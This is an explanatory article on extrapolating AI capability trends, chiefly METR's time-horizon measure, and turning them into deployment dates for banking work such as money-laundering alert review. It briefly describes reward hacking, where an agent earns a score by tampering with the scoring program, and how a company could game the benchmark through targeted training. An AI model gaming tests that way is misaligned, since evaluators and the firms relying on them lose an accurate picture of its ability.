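# From AI capability trends to deployment dates in regulated finance

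## What a capability forecast says and what a deployment date requires

AI capability forecasting uses the past rate of improvement in AI systems to estimate when they will be able to do a given piece of work. Forecasters score successive systems on the same tasks, fit a curve to the scores and extend it into the future. Banks, insurers and their regulators use the resulting dates to judge when software might take over work such as deciding on loan applications or checking payments for signs of money laundering. The forecast date is when some system will probably pass a test, but a bank needs to know when it can hand over the work and still be accountable for the result.

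### Models, agents and benchmarks

Most current forecasts are about large language models, programs that developers train on enormous amounts of text until they can answer questions, summarise documents or write code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main phases of this training. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from its data. In post-training, developers refine it, partly by rewarding answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem or code that runs. Much financial work can't be checked this way, which is one reason to be careful when applying results from programming to banking.

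An agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. The surrounding software gives the model a description of the task, and the model replies with an action, such as a search of a customer database. The software runs the search and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the model produces a final answer. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of tests for such systems, finds no widely accepted definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the word for systems that plan and act "with little to no human oversight". Taken strictly, that would exclude a system that prepares a case and then waits for an employee's approval. A cautious bank would want to begin with such a system, so the first definition above, which is broader, is more useful in finance.

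A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so testers can use it to compare a model from 2024 with one from 2026. The result is usually a success rate, the share of attempts that satisfy the rule. This average can hide how much results vary between tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page of ongoing measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, gives an example. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would not help with the tasks it always fails.

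METR measures models by their time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, which METR estimates by timing skilled people on the same tasks. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the work is, but an agent that completes the work correctly typically finishes several times faster than a person.

Extrapolation extends a fitted curve beyond the dates covered by the data. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, did this in January 2026. The best measured model then had a horizon of about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. That trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Cotra suspected that the pace had increased and guessed 24 hours. Within six weeks, METR estimated that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12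 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the January forecast much too conservative.

### Doubling times

Growth is exponential when a quantity takes the same time to double however large it already is. Let H0 be the time horizon at the start, D the doubling time in months, and t the number of months since the start. Then

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/D)

After D months the exponent is 1 and the horizon has doubled, and after 2D months it has quadrupled. Setting t to 12 gives the growth factor over a year, 2^(12/D).

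Three values of D matter for current forecasts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, gives 131 days (a little over four months) for models released since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, an online article from early 2026, gives about 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025 alone, or growth of about ten times a year (exactly ten times would be 3.6 months).

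| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times | 23 months |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times | 13 months |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | about 100 times | 12 months |

Rounding a doubling time of 131 days to 4 months instead of 4.3 raises the implied growth from about sevenfold to eightfold a year.

Over a few years, the choice of doubling time D affects the forecast far more than almost anything else. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, another online article from early 2026, used the seven-month trend and projected week-long tasks in 2028. *METR Time Horizons* used a doubling time of about 3.5 months and projected six-month tasks in early 2028 if the pace held, which its author doubted. The projected date also depends on what counts as a week. A horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 that doubles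 every seven months reaches a 40-hour working week in about a year, but a 168-hour calendar week only in spring 2028.

On an ordinary chart, exponential growth hugs the bottom and then shoots upwards. Forecasters therefore tend to use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications: the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from 16 to 32. A horizon that doubles every D months climbs one such step every D months, and that is a straight line. In symbols,

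log₂ H(t) = log₂ H0 + t/D

so the slope is 1/D. If the points bend upwards from the line, the doubling time is shrinking. To read off a date, a forecaster turns the formula round: the time needed to reach a horizon H is t = D × log₂(H/H0). Going from five hours to 40 takes three doublings, which is 21 months at the seven-month pace and just under 11 months at the 3.6-month pace.

The logarithmic scale also makes uncertainty look small. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate, which appears on the chart as a bar of moderate length. The upper bound is more than 12 times the lower bound, and horizons that double every seven months would take about two years to grow that much.

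### What makes a financial function regulated

A financial function is regulated when the firm is accountable for it to a supervisor, a public authority that can inspect and penalise the firm. Three examples show different ways in which such work can be hard to measure with a simple score.

Many countries forbid consumer lenders to discriminate by sex or race, and in the United States a lender must give a refused applicant the specific reasons. A model that predicts defaults well is therefore not enough if it leaves the lender unable to explain a refusal.

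Money-laundering checks begin with software that flags unusual payments. An analyst looks into each alert and either closes it with a written explanation or passes it on, and the bank reports the suspicious cases to the authorities. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, so a program's success rate can be misleading. If 95 alerts in 100 are harmless, a program that closes every alert scores 95% but misses all five suspicious cases.

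Investment advice has to suit the client's means, aims and tolerance for loss. Its results may take years to appear, and even then a gain or loss doesn't prove that the advice was good or bad. Advice therefore can't be tested in seconds, as computer code often can.

The firm remains responsible for all these functions, whether a person or a model does the work, and even if it bought the model from a supplier. It needs evidence that the system works, and it needs records that let it reconstruct a decision later, though supervisors' exact requirements differ by country and function.

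### Four stages of deployment

A bank that says it "uses AI for alert review" might be running anything from a trial on old files to a system that closes cases by itself. These arrangements fall into four stages, based on how much a person still does on each case.

| Deployment stage | Division of work | Example: a money-laundering alert |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | The system handles a limited set of cases as a trial, and staff do the work as before | The system assesses last year's alerts and staff compare its answers with their own |
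| Assistance to staff | The system supplies material, and a person does the task and decides | The system gathers the account history and drafts a summary for the analyst |
| Action with human sign-off | The system completes the case, and nothing takes effect until a person approves | The system proposes to close the alert and an analyst confirms |
| Action without case-by-case review | The system completes the case and acts, and people check samples and overall results | The system closes the alert and staff audit some closures each month |

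The sign-off stage matches the *International AI Safety Report 2026* definition of a "human in the loop", under which people review and approve actions before the system carries them out. The protection this gives depends on the reviewer. The report's glossary also defines automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny. If an analyst approves 300 closures a day without opening the files, the system is in effect acting without review, and the bank may never have tested it for that.

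The stage also determines how reliable the system must be. As a reader commented under *METR Time Horizons*, users need a higher probability of success when they cannot easily verify the result and when failure has serious consequences. An analyst who finds an error in a draft summary loses a few minutes, but if the system wrongly closes an alert without human approval, quite possibly nobody will notice.

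### Four dates between the benchmark and routine use

AI forecasts often conflate different events. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it has measurable effects on society. They say that a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment until 2045 may both be correct. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Wording alone can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years, so the 69-year gap between the medians is not a reliable measure of how long adoption takes. The survey is better evidence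 of how much forecasts depend on which event researchers are asked about.

A regulated firm has to clear two hurdles between the date a capability exists and the date it is deployed, so there are four dates to distinguish.

Extrapolating a capability trend gives only the benchmark date, which is the day some model first reaches a stated success rate on test tasks of the relevant difficulty.

The reliability date is when a system handles enough of the firm's own cases correctly, including repeats and variants of the same case. METR warns against treating a long horizon as proof that AI can automate jobs. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. Its human times correspond to a newcomer with little background, who is slower than an experienced employee on familiar work. Horizons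 also shrink as the required success rate rises. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best systems succeeded 50% of the time on software tasks that take people just over two hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks that take 25 minutes. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Results from inside AI companies also suggest a wide gap between tests and daily work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that benchmark-based horizons at 80% success are 33 times those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times those on Google's.

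The permission date is the first date on which the law and the firm's own risk managers allow the system to do this work at this stage, and the firm is confident it could defend the decision to its supervisor. These conditions may be especially hard to meet for agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts the risks agents create among the leading bottlenecks to their adoption.

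The last date is the routine-use date, when the system does the work every day. By then the firm has connected the system to its records, trained the staff and stopped using the old procedure.

Some of this can happen in parallel. For example, a bank can prepare its approval papers while tests are still running. It can also use a system routinely as an assistant for years before letting it act without review. A deployment date therefore means little without a stated function and stage.

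A bank might receive 10,000 money-laundering alerts a month, each of which takes an analyst about an hour. METR puts the 50% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, at 60 minutes on software tasks. A planner who mistook the benchmark date for the date of routine use would have stopped hiring analysts that spring. Even on the generous assumption that the software result carried over to alerts, the system would have mishandled 5,000 of them a month.

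The bank's later dates in this example are invented but unremarkable. Tests on its own past alerts first show an acceptable error rate in January 2027. Approval for the system to act with human sign-off comes in October 2027, and the system handles most alerts by October 2028. The planner read the benchmark accurately, but the planner's deployment date was about three and a half years too early.

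Faster progress would close only part of that gap. A shorter doubling time brings forward the benchmark date, and probably the reliability date too, but it doesn't directly shorten the 21 months that the bank spends on approval and installation after January 2027. Sarma and colleagues raise the possibility that sufficiently capable systems will speed up their own deployment. If the bank could use one to write the connecting software and draft the test documentation, approval and installation would take less than 21 months.

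## Choosing and reading a measure of progress

The benchmark date is the earliest of the four dates a bank must distinguish, and it depends on which score the forecaster extrapolates. Most published scores are percentages, which work for comparing current models. But percentages stop at 100%, and a forecaster needs a score with no upper limit to see exponential growth.

### Why percentage scores flatten

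A test score of 45% can double only once, because it can't exceed 100%. Humanity's Last Exam, a test that Dan Hendrycks and others published in early 2025, has difficult questions on subjects from chemistry to law. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best model when the test was released scored 13.4%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 later scored 44.7%. The later score is 3.3 times the earlier one, and multiplying it by 3.3 again would give an impossible 149%.

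Progress near the top of a benchmark's scale also looks smaller than it is. A model that moves from 96% to 98% gains two points but makes half as many errors, which would matter a great deal to a bank. Eventually the best models all score too close to the maximum to tell apart, and testers write a harder benchmark. Understanding AI points out that there is no obvious way to compare scores on different tests, so a forecaster ends up with a series of short curves that each flatten out.

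### METR's time horizon, step by step

METR's time horizon gets round the ceiling, because task length has no upper limit.

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 set has 228 tasks: 66 very short software tasks, 157 tasks from the HCAST collection, and five machine-learning research problems from the RE-Bench collection. They take humans anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. Many tasks are closely related, so METR groups them into about 80 families and gives each task from a large family less weight.

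Next, METR pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks while being timed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the typical number of attempts at around four per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which means multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. This gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. For attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Nguyen and Fithian find that METR has no usable times for 29% of the tasks, and for these it relies on an expert's estimate.

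METR then runs the AI agent on every task, typically six to eight times, and marks each attempt as a pass or fail. Reviewers check suspicious passes for reward hacking, in which an agent gets the score without doing the work, for example by tampering with the scoring program.

The fourth step is to fit a logistic curve for each model. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks to nearly 0% on very long ones. If t is the human time for a task, METR's formula for the probability of success comes down to

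p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A program searches for the h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most probable.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line to the points. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

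Suppose a tester has tasks of four lengths and tries the best available model on them once a year. The models are invented, and β is 1 for all of them.

| Model | 15-minute tasks | 1-hour tasks | 4-hour tasks | 16-hour tasks | Average score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | 80% | 50% | 20% | 6% | 39% | 1 hour |
| B (after 1 year) | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 61% | 4 hours |
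| C (after 2 years) | 98% | 94% | 80% | 50% | 81% | 16 hours |
| D (after 3 years) | over 99% | 98% | 94% | 80% | 93% | 64 hours |

For model A on a four-hour task, t/h is 4 and p is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The horizon quadruples every year, so it doubles every six months. But the average score rises by 22 points, then 20, then 12, so someone who saw only that column would conclude that progress was slowing.

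Model D's 64-hour horizon is less reliable than the other three models' horizons. D passes 80% of the longest tasks in the set, so the tester had to extend the fitted curve beyond the data to estimate where its success rate would fall to 50%.

### The task sets from March 2025 to November 2026

METR has twice had to find harder tasks for this reason. Its March 2025 paper, which reported the seven-month doubling time, used 170 tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks used to calculate that doubling time mostly took people eight hours or less.

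Time Horizon 1.1 followed in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was faulty or easy to cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for the strongest models less uncertain. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate on the old set and 2.3 times on the new one.

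The new task set also changed the measured horizons of the same models. GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because older models scored lower and newer ones higher, the trend line became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR considers the new set an improvement, though it thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Since a change of tasks alone can shorten the doubling time by a fifth, a small change in that figure may not reflect a change in AI progress.

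The starting year matters even more. In the January 2026 analysis, the doubling time is 196 days if the trend line starts in 2019 but 89 days if it starts in 2024.

By May 2026 the enlarged set was also nearing the limit of what it could measure. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on new and harder tasks. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on the tasks with checkable answers, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The update also includes more open-ended tasks, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that models did less well on these.

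A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, so the November figure lies between the 131 and 89 days that METR had found in January. A forecaster who combines results from different task sets, going from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, gets 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. The difference may come partly from the change of tasks and partly from using two points instead of a full trend line. It is safer to estimate the doubling time from many models that attempted the same tasks.

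### Capability indices

Timing people on tasks is expensive, and METR doesn't measure every model. In mid-2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. A capability index doesn't require human timings. For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines each model's results on many ordinary benchmarks into a single score.

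The method comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics for comparing people who have answered different test questions. In the two-parameter version, every benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope a, and every model has a capability c. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope sets how sharply scores rise around that point. A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores.

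Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0 and a hard one has difficulty 3, both with a slope of 1. A model of capability 1 scores 73% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. At capability 3 the scores are 95% and 50%, and at capability 5 they are 99% and 88%. The same gain in capability, from 3 to 5, therefore adds four points on the easy benchmark and 38 on the hard one. Epoch can use models that took both tests to put the benchmarks on a common scale and connect the short curves that percentage scores produce.

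METR's curve has the same form, except that METR gives each model its own slope. It uses the logarithm of human time for difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon for capability. A linear rise in an index and exponential growth in a horizon can therefore describe the same progress. The main difference is that Epoch estimates difficulty from the scores. As Nguyen and Fithian note, this allows it to combine many benchmarks but makes the result harder to interpret. A manager can picture 12 hours of skilled work, whereas a capability of 5 has no meaning outside the index.

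A common objection is that such scores only rank models. Suppose three successive models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3, which looks like steady progress. Replacing every capability and difficulty with e raised to that power, and rewriting the formula to keep its predictions the same, gives the models scores of 2.7, 7.4 and 20, which looks like exponential growth. No benchmark result could show which version is right, because both predict the same results. The scores establish the order of the models, but the size of the steps between them depends on the formula Epoch chose.

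This is correct, and it partly applies to time horizons too. Hours exist outside the test, but a tenfold increase in hours may not always add the same amount of difficulty. METR assumes a straight line between difficulty and the log of human time. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and fitted a flexible curve instead. Their curve is almost flat between two and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Moving from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

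They also calculated a plain ability score for each model, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the scores almost matched the horizons from METR's straight-line method, and were closer to those than to their own corrected horizons. METR's chart may therefore be more like a capability index labelled in hours than most readers assume.

### How large the errors are

These measures are much better at showing the pace of progress than at showing how capable any one new model is. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR computes such intervals by drawing random samples from its task families, tasks and attempts and recomputing the horizon each time. The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the benchmark was close to saturation. Cotra counts 19 software tasks in the set that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them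 at least some of the time.

Getting much more information would require new tasks, because running the same ones more often would hardly help. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if repeated attempts were independent, a model would pass all of them or fail all of them on about 60% of tasks. The actual figure is 83%, so the eighth attempt usually has the same result as the first.

With so few hard tasks left, results on easy ones can change the estimate substantially. In a March 2026 research note, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Removing those few failures lowered the horizon because they had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

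A mistake in METR's own program had a similar effect. The program included regularization, a penalty that pulls fitted values towards zero. Here it reduced the slopes, making all the curves slightly too shallow. When METR corrected this on 3 March 2026, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

METR also left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public. Most models' estimates changed by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from a handful of RE-Bench problems on which Opus 4.6 had done far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

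The errors in human times are more worrying, because METR's intervals leave them out. METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true time, and that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of three. Tasks are more likely to be listed among the longest if their times were overestimated, so the best models' horizons are probably too long.

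Counting failed human attempts would instead lengthen the horizons. If one person finishes a task in six hours and another gives up after ten, METR records six. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included the failures in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The same reanalysis tested a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people, as if METR had hired unusually slow or fast people throughout. This changed horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

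The reason is that an error common to all the human times multiplies every horizon by the same factor. On a logarithmic scale the whole line moves up or down and keeps its slope. Someone who forecasts from that line will be wrong by a fixed number of months, however far ahead the forecast reaches. For a forecaster who starts from the newest model's horizon and uses the 3.6-month doubling time, the shifts are roughly these:

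| Source of error | Effect on the horizon | Shift in the forecast date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularization mistake corrected | up to 20% lower | up to 1 month later | METR |
| Other reasonable curves | up to 35% lower | up to 2 months later | METR |
| Public tasks left out (Opus 4.6) | 40% lower | nearly 3 months later | METR |
| Noise in human times removed | about 30% lower (0 to 60%) | about 2 months later (0 to 5) | METR |
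| Failed human attempts counted | 28% to 47% higher | 1 to 2 months earlier | ErnestScribbler |
| Human times all too long or too short | 2.3 times either way | 4 months either way | ErnestScribbler |
| Choice of tasks (Opus 4.6) | 5.3 to 66 hours instead of 12 | 4 months later to 9 months earlier | Cotra |

The errors overlap, so adding them up would be wrong. With a seven-month doubling time, each shift is about twice as long.

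An error that grows with task length is more dangerous because it changes the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, and asked METR for the data. If METR did, the long tasks look shorter than they should, and AI has improved faster than the chart suggests. METR's Tom Cunningham has also pointed out that most long tasks have no measured times, so a consistent error in the estimates could make METR misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

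An error in the lengths of the long tasks matters more when the trend is measured over fewer doublings. METR's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13 doublings, so if the long tasks are wrong by a factor of two, that adds or removes one doubling in 13. But there are only about six doublings between GPT-4, at about four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, at just over five hours, so the same error changes the doubling time over that stretch by about a sixth. The short doubling times of recent years, which produce the earliest forecast dates, are therefore less certain than the seven-month one.

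### Witkin's critique and METR's own account

Nathan Witkin, who wrote the essay *Against the METR Graph*, raises objections that wider error bars would not address. In a comment published by Transformer, an outlet that covers AI, he criticizes the use of guessed human completion times and unrealistic tasks, and says that the leading AI companies tune their models aggressively for such benchmarks. METR has found similar trends on benchmarks from other fields, but Witkin argues that these benchmarks have the same faults, so their errors are correlated and their agreement proves little.

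ErnestScribbler's reanalysis partly answers the complaint about guessed times, which distort the horizons far more than the pace at which they grow. It does not address tuning. If companies train harder each year on tasks like METR's, their models' scores will rise faster than the models' ability at other work, and the slope will overstate how fast that ability is improving.

*How to game the METR plot* describes how a company could do this. At the time, only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours. HCAST comes with a public description of every task, and most tasks in this range are cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises. A company could buy practice material on the same topics without seeing the tasks. METR's comparison of public and private tasks might well not reveal this, because the descriptions cover the private tasks too.

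A lead researcher on METR's March 2025 paper set out its limits nine months later in a piece for METR. The researcher wrote that companies can train on anything a program can grade, so METR could avoid overstating real performance only by building more realistic tasks than the companies do, which is hard. The researcher did not know whether Claude Opus 4.5's true time horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. METR's choices about human completion times could also change the results by more than a quarter, since top engineers, for example, would have been faster than the people it hired.

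The author still defends the long-run rate of improvement on software and research tasks. The reanalysis supports that claim with respect to human times. Witkin's point about tuning is unresolved, and a bank has more reason to worry about it than a software company, because skill a model gained by practising on code may not carry over to alert files.

### Which measure suits which question

The best measure of the general pace of AI progress is a doubling time estimated from many models that attempted the same tasks. A capability index is a useful check because it draws on other benchmarks and can include models that METR hasn't measured. A bank choosing between two suppliers' models can instead use a percentage score on a relevant test, provided that neither model is close to the test's ceiling.

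A planner setting dates can compare a horizon in hours with the length of a job, but it is easy to mistake the total workload for the length of one task. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, since they split into independent pieces. Similarly, a bank with 10,000 alerts a month has a one-hour task that it repeats 10,000 times. It has no reason to wait for a model with a month-long horizon, and such a model might still get too many alerts wrong.

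Cotra doubts that very long horizons mean much. Most software projects that take many months look like bundles of tasks that each take a few weeks. A colleague has proposed measuring such projects by how long a team would need.

Before measuring progress in hours of human work, the bank should check that the time a task takes people predicts whether the AI succeeds at it. It predicts success well on METR's software tasks. METR found only a weak relationship for questions about videos, and Nguyen and Fithian cite similar results from Mertens and colleagues across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If the system fails as often on alerts that people review quickly as on those that take them longer, a time horizon for alert review is meaningless. The bank would do better to measure the system's success rate on the bank's own past alerts, separately for the suspicious and the harmless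 ones. The score's 100% ceiling is an advantage here because the bank needs to know how far below it the system still falls.

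## Testing whether growth is exponential

A doubling time gives correct future dates only if horizons keep doubling at the same pace. Several curves other than an exponential also fit the data closely, but they reach month-long tasks at different times or never.

### The rival curves

Let y be the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon and t the time since the start. Exponential growth is then the straight line y = a + bt, where a is the starting value of y and 1/b is the doubling time.

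Growth is faster than exponential if the line bends upwards. The simplest version adds a squared term, y = a + bt + ct², with c above zero. A more extreme version is the hyperbola y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at time t₀. Steadily shrinking doubling times have the same result. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the first n doublings take

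3.6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

This total stays below 36 months however large n is, so the horizon would become infinite within three years. Such a curve can therefore only describe a limited period.

An S-curve has a ceiling, γ:

H = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁t + δ₂)))

While the horizon H is far below γ, it grows almost exactly exponentially. Growth in hours is fastest at the inflection point, where H is half of γ, and then slows. The slowdown appears earlier in the doubling time. By the inflection point, H is growing at half its original percentage rate, so a logarithmic chart already shows a clear bend.

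The last candidate is two straight lines with a break at time t_b. Before the break y = a + bt, and after it

y = a + b·t_b + j + b′(t − t_b)

where j is a sudden jump and b′ is the new slope. A jump with no change of slope brings every later date forward by the same number of months. A steeper slope saves more time the further ahead the forecast goes.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

A curve with more parameters can nearly always fit past data more closely, so a close fit is weak evidence that the curve will predict well. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) therefore scored curves on results that came after the data used to fit them.

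Epoch used four measures of capability: its own index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the WeirdML V2 benchmark. On WeirdML, a model has five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The curves are listed here from the slowest implied growth to the fastest.

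| Curve | Formula for the score y | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | One constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and the rest | A jump and a new pace |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break | A new pace from a date that the data determine |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Slight acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
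| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration of adjustable strength |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Strong acceleration |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score at t₀ |

METR's horizons are expressed as logarithms here, so the "global linear" row describes ordinary exponential growth in hours. In the "exponential" row, the logarithm itself grows exponentially.

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first prominent one.

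Epoch scored the curves by expanding-window cross-validation, which mimics a forecaster updating after each release. For METR's horizons, Epoch first fitted every curve to models released up to January 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the later results. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated the process. For the other measures, the first cutoffs ranged from June 2024 to January 2025, so that each curve started with at least four or five points. Epoch decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff.

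Frequent releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch prepared the data in four ways. One version included only models that set a new record, and another included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two had a value for every day, either by carrying the record forward or by drawing a line between records. Epoch also removed single observations or blocks of data to see whether the ranking changed.

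Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Fitting separate trends for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across those three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, so their time horizons doubled in a third to half the time. The conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

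The exception was WeirdML, which a single straight line predicted best. Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on working with so few attempts and no tools. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break in the trend.

This is good evidence that progress sped up around 2024. It is weaker evidence about what happens next, because several of the accelerating curves predicted individual measures about as well as the reasoning split did, and their forecasts differ widely. The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight, since a forecaster in January 2024 would not have known to draw a separate line for reasoning models. None of the eight formulas has a ceiling, so the comparison did not test an S-curve.

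The more serious limit for a bank is that the three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and developers can train on the result. Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much, so a planner who applies the faster slope to investment advice is assuming that progress there sped up equally.

### Four curves through METR's data

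A statistical reanalysis on LessWrong, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, did include a curve with a ceiling. Like Epoch's index, it uses item response theory, but it estimates ability and its trend over time in a single step. METR's own method does not separately model differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length.

The reanalysis compared a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve. All four fitted the data about equally well, but their forecasts differed. For each curve, the table gives the average predicted date for a 50% success rate, with a 95% credible interval. If the curve is right, the date has a 95% probability of falling within that interval.

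| Trend in ability | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

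The straight-line and quadratic fits give dates ten months apart for one-month tasks and 31 months apart for 125-year tasks. The author says the intervals are too narrow because the calculation treats METR's human completion times as exact.

The "month" in this table appears to be a calendar month of about 720 hours. The straight line has a doubling time of 4.3 months and, from a horizon of roughly five hours in late 2025, would reach a 167-hour working month by autumn 2027. Going from 167 hours to 720 takes another 2.1 doublings, or nine months at that pace, so misreading the unit would cause almost as large an error as choosing the wrong curve.

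November's results don't settle whether growth is exponential. Kinniment and colleagues measured 27 hours. If that figure doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach 720 hours in about April 2028, which is within the intervals for all three curves that keep rising.

The power law also allowed for growth slower than exponential, but the estimates ruled that out for this type of curve. The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. The estimated date hardly moved from the initial assumption, so METR's results contained almost no information about it.

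A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly faster power law would fit the whole period best. The author then added the older models. The four curves still fitted about equally well, but the data had a visible kink that no single smooth curve fitted easily.

Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, tested a line with a break. The break fell in early 2024, when the slope on the ability scale rose from 0.41 to 3.14. In the mixture of the broken and straight lines that predicted best, the broken line had 64% of the weight, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win".

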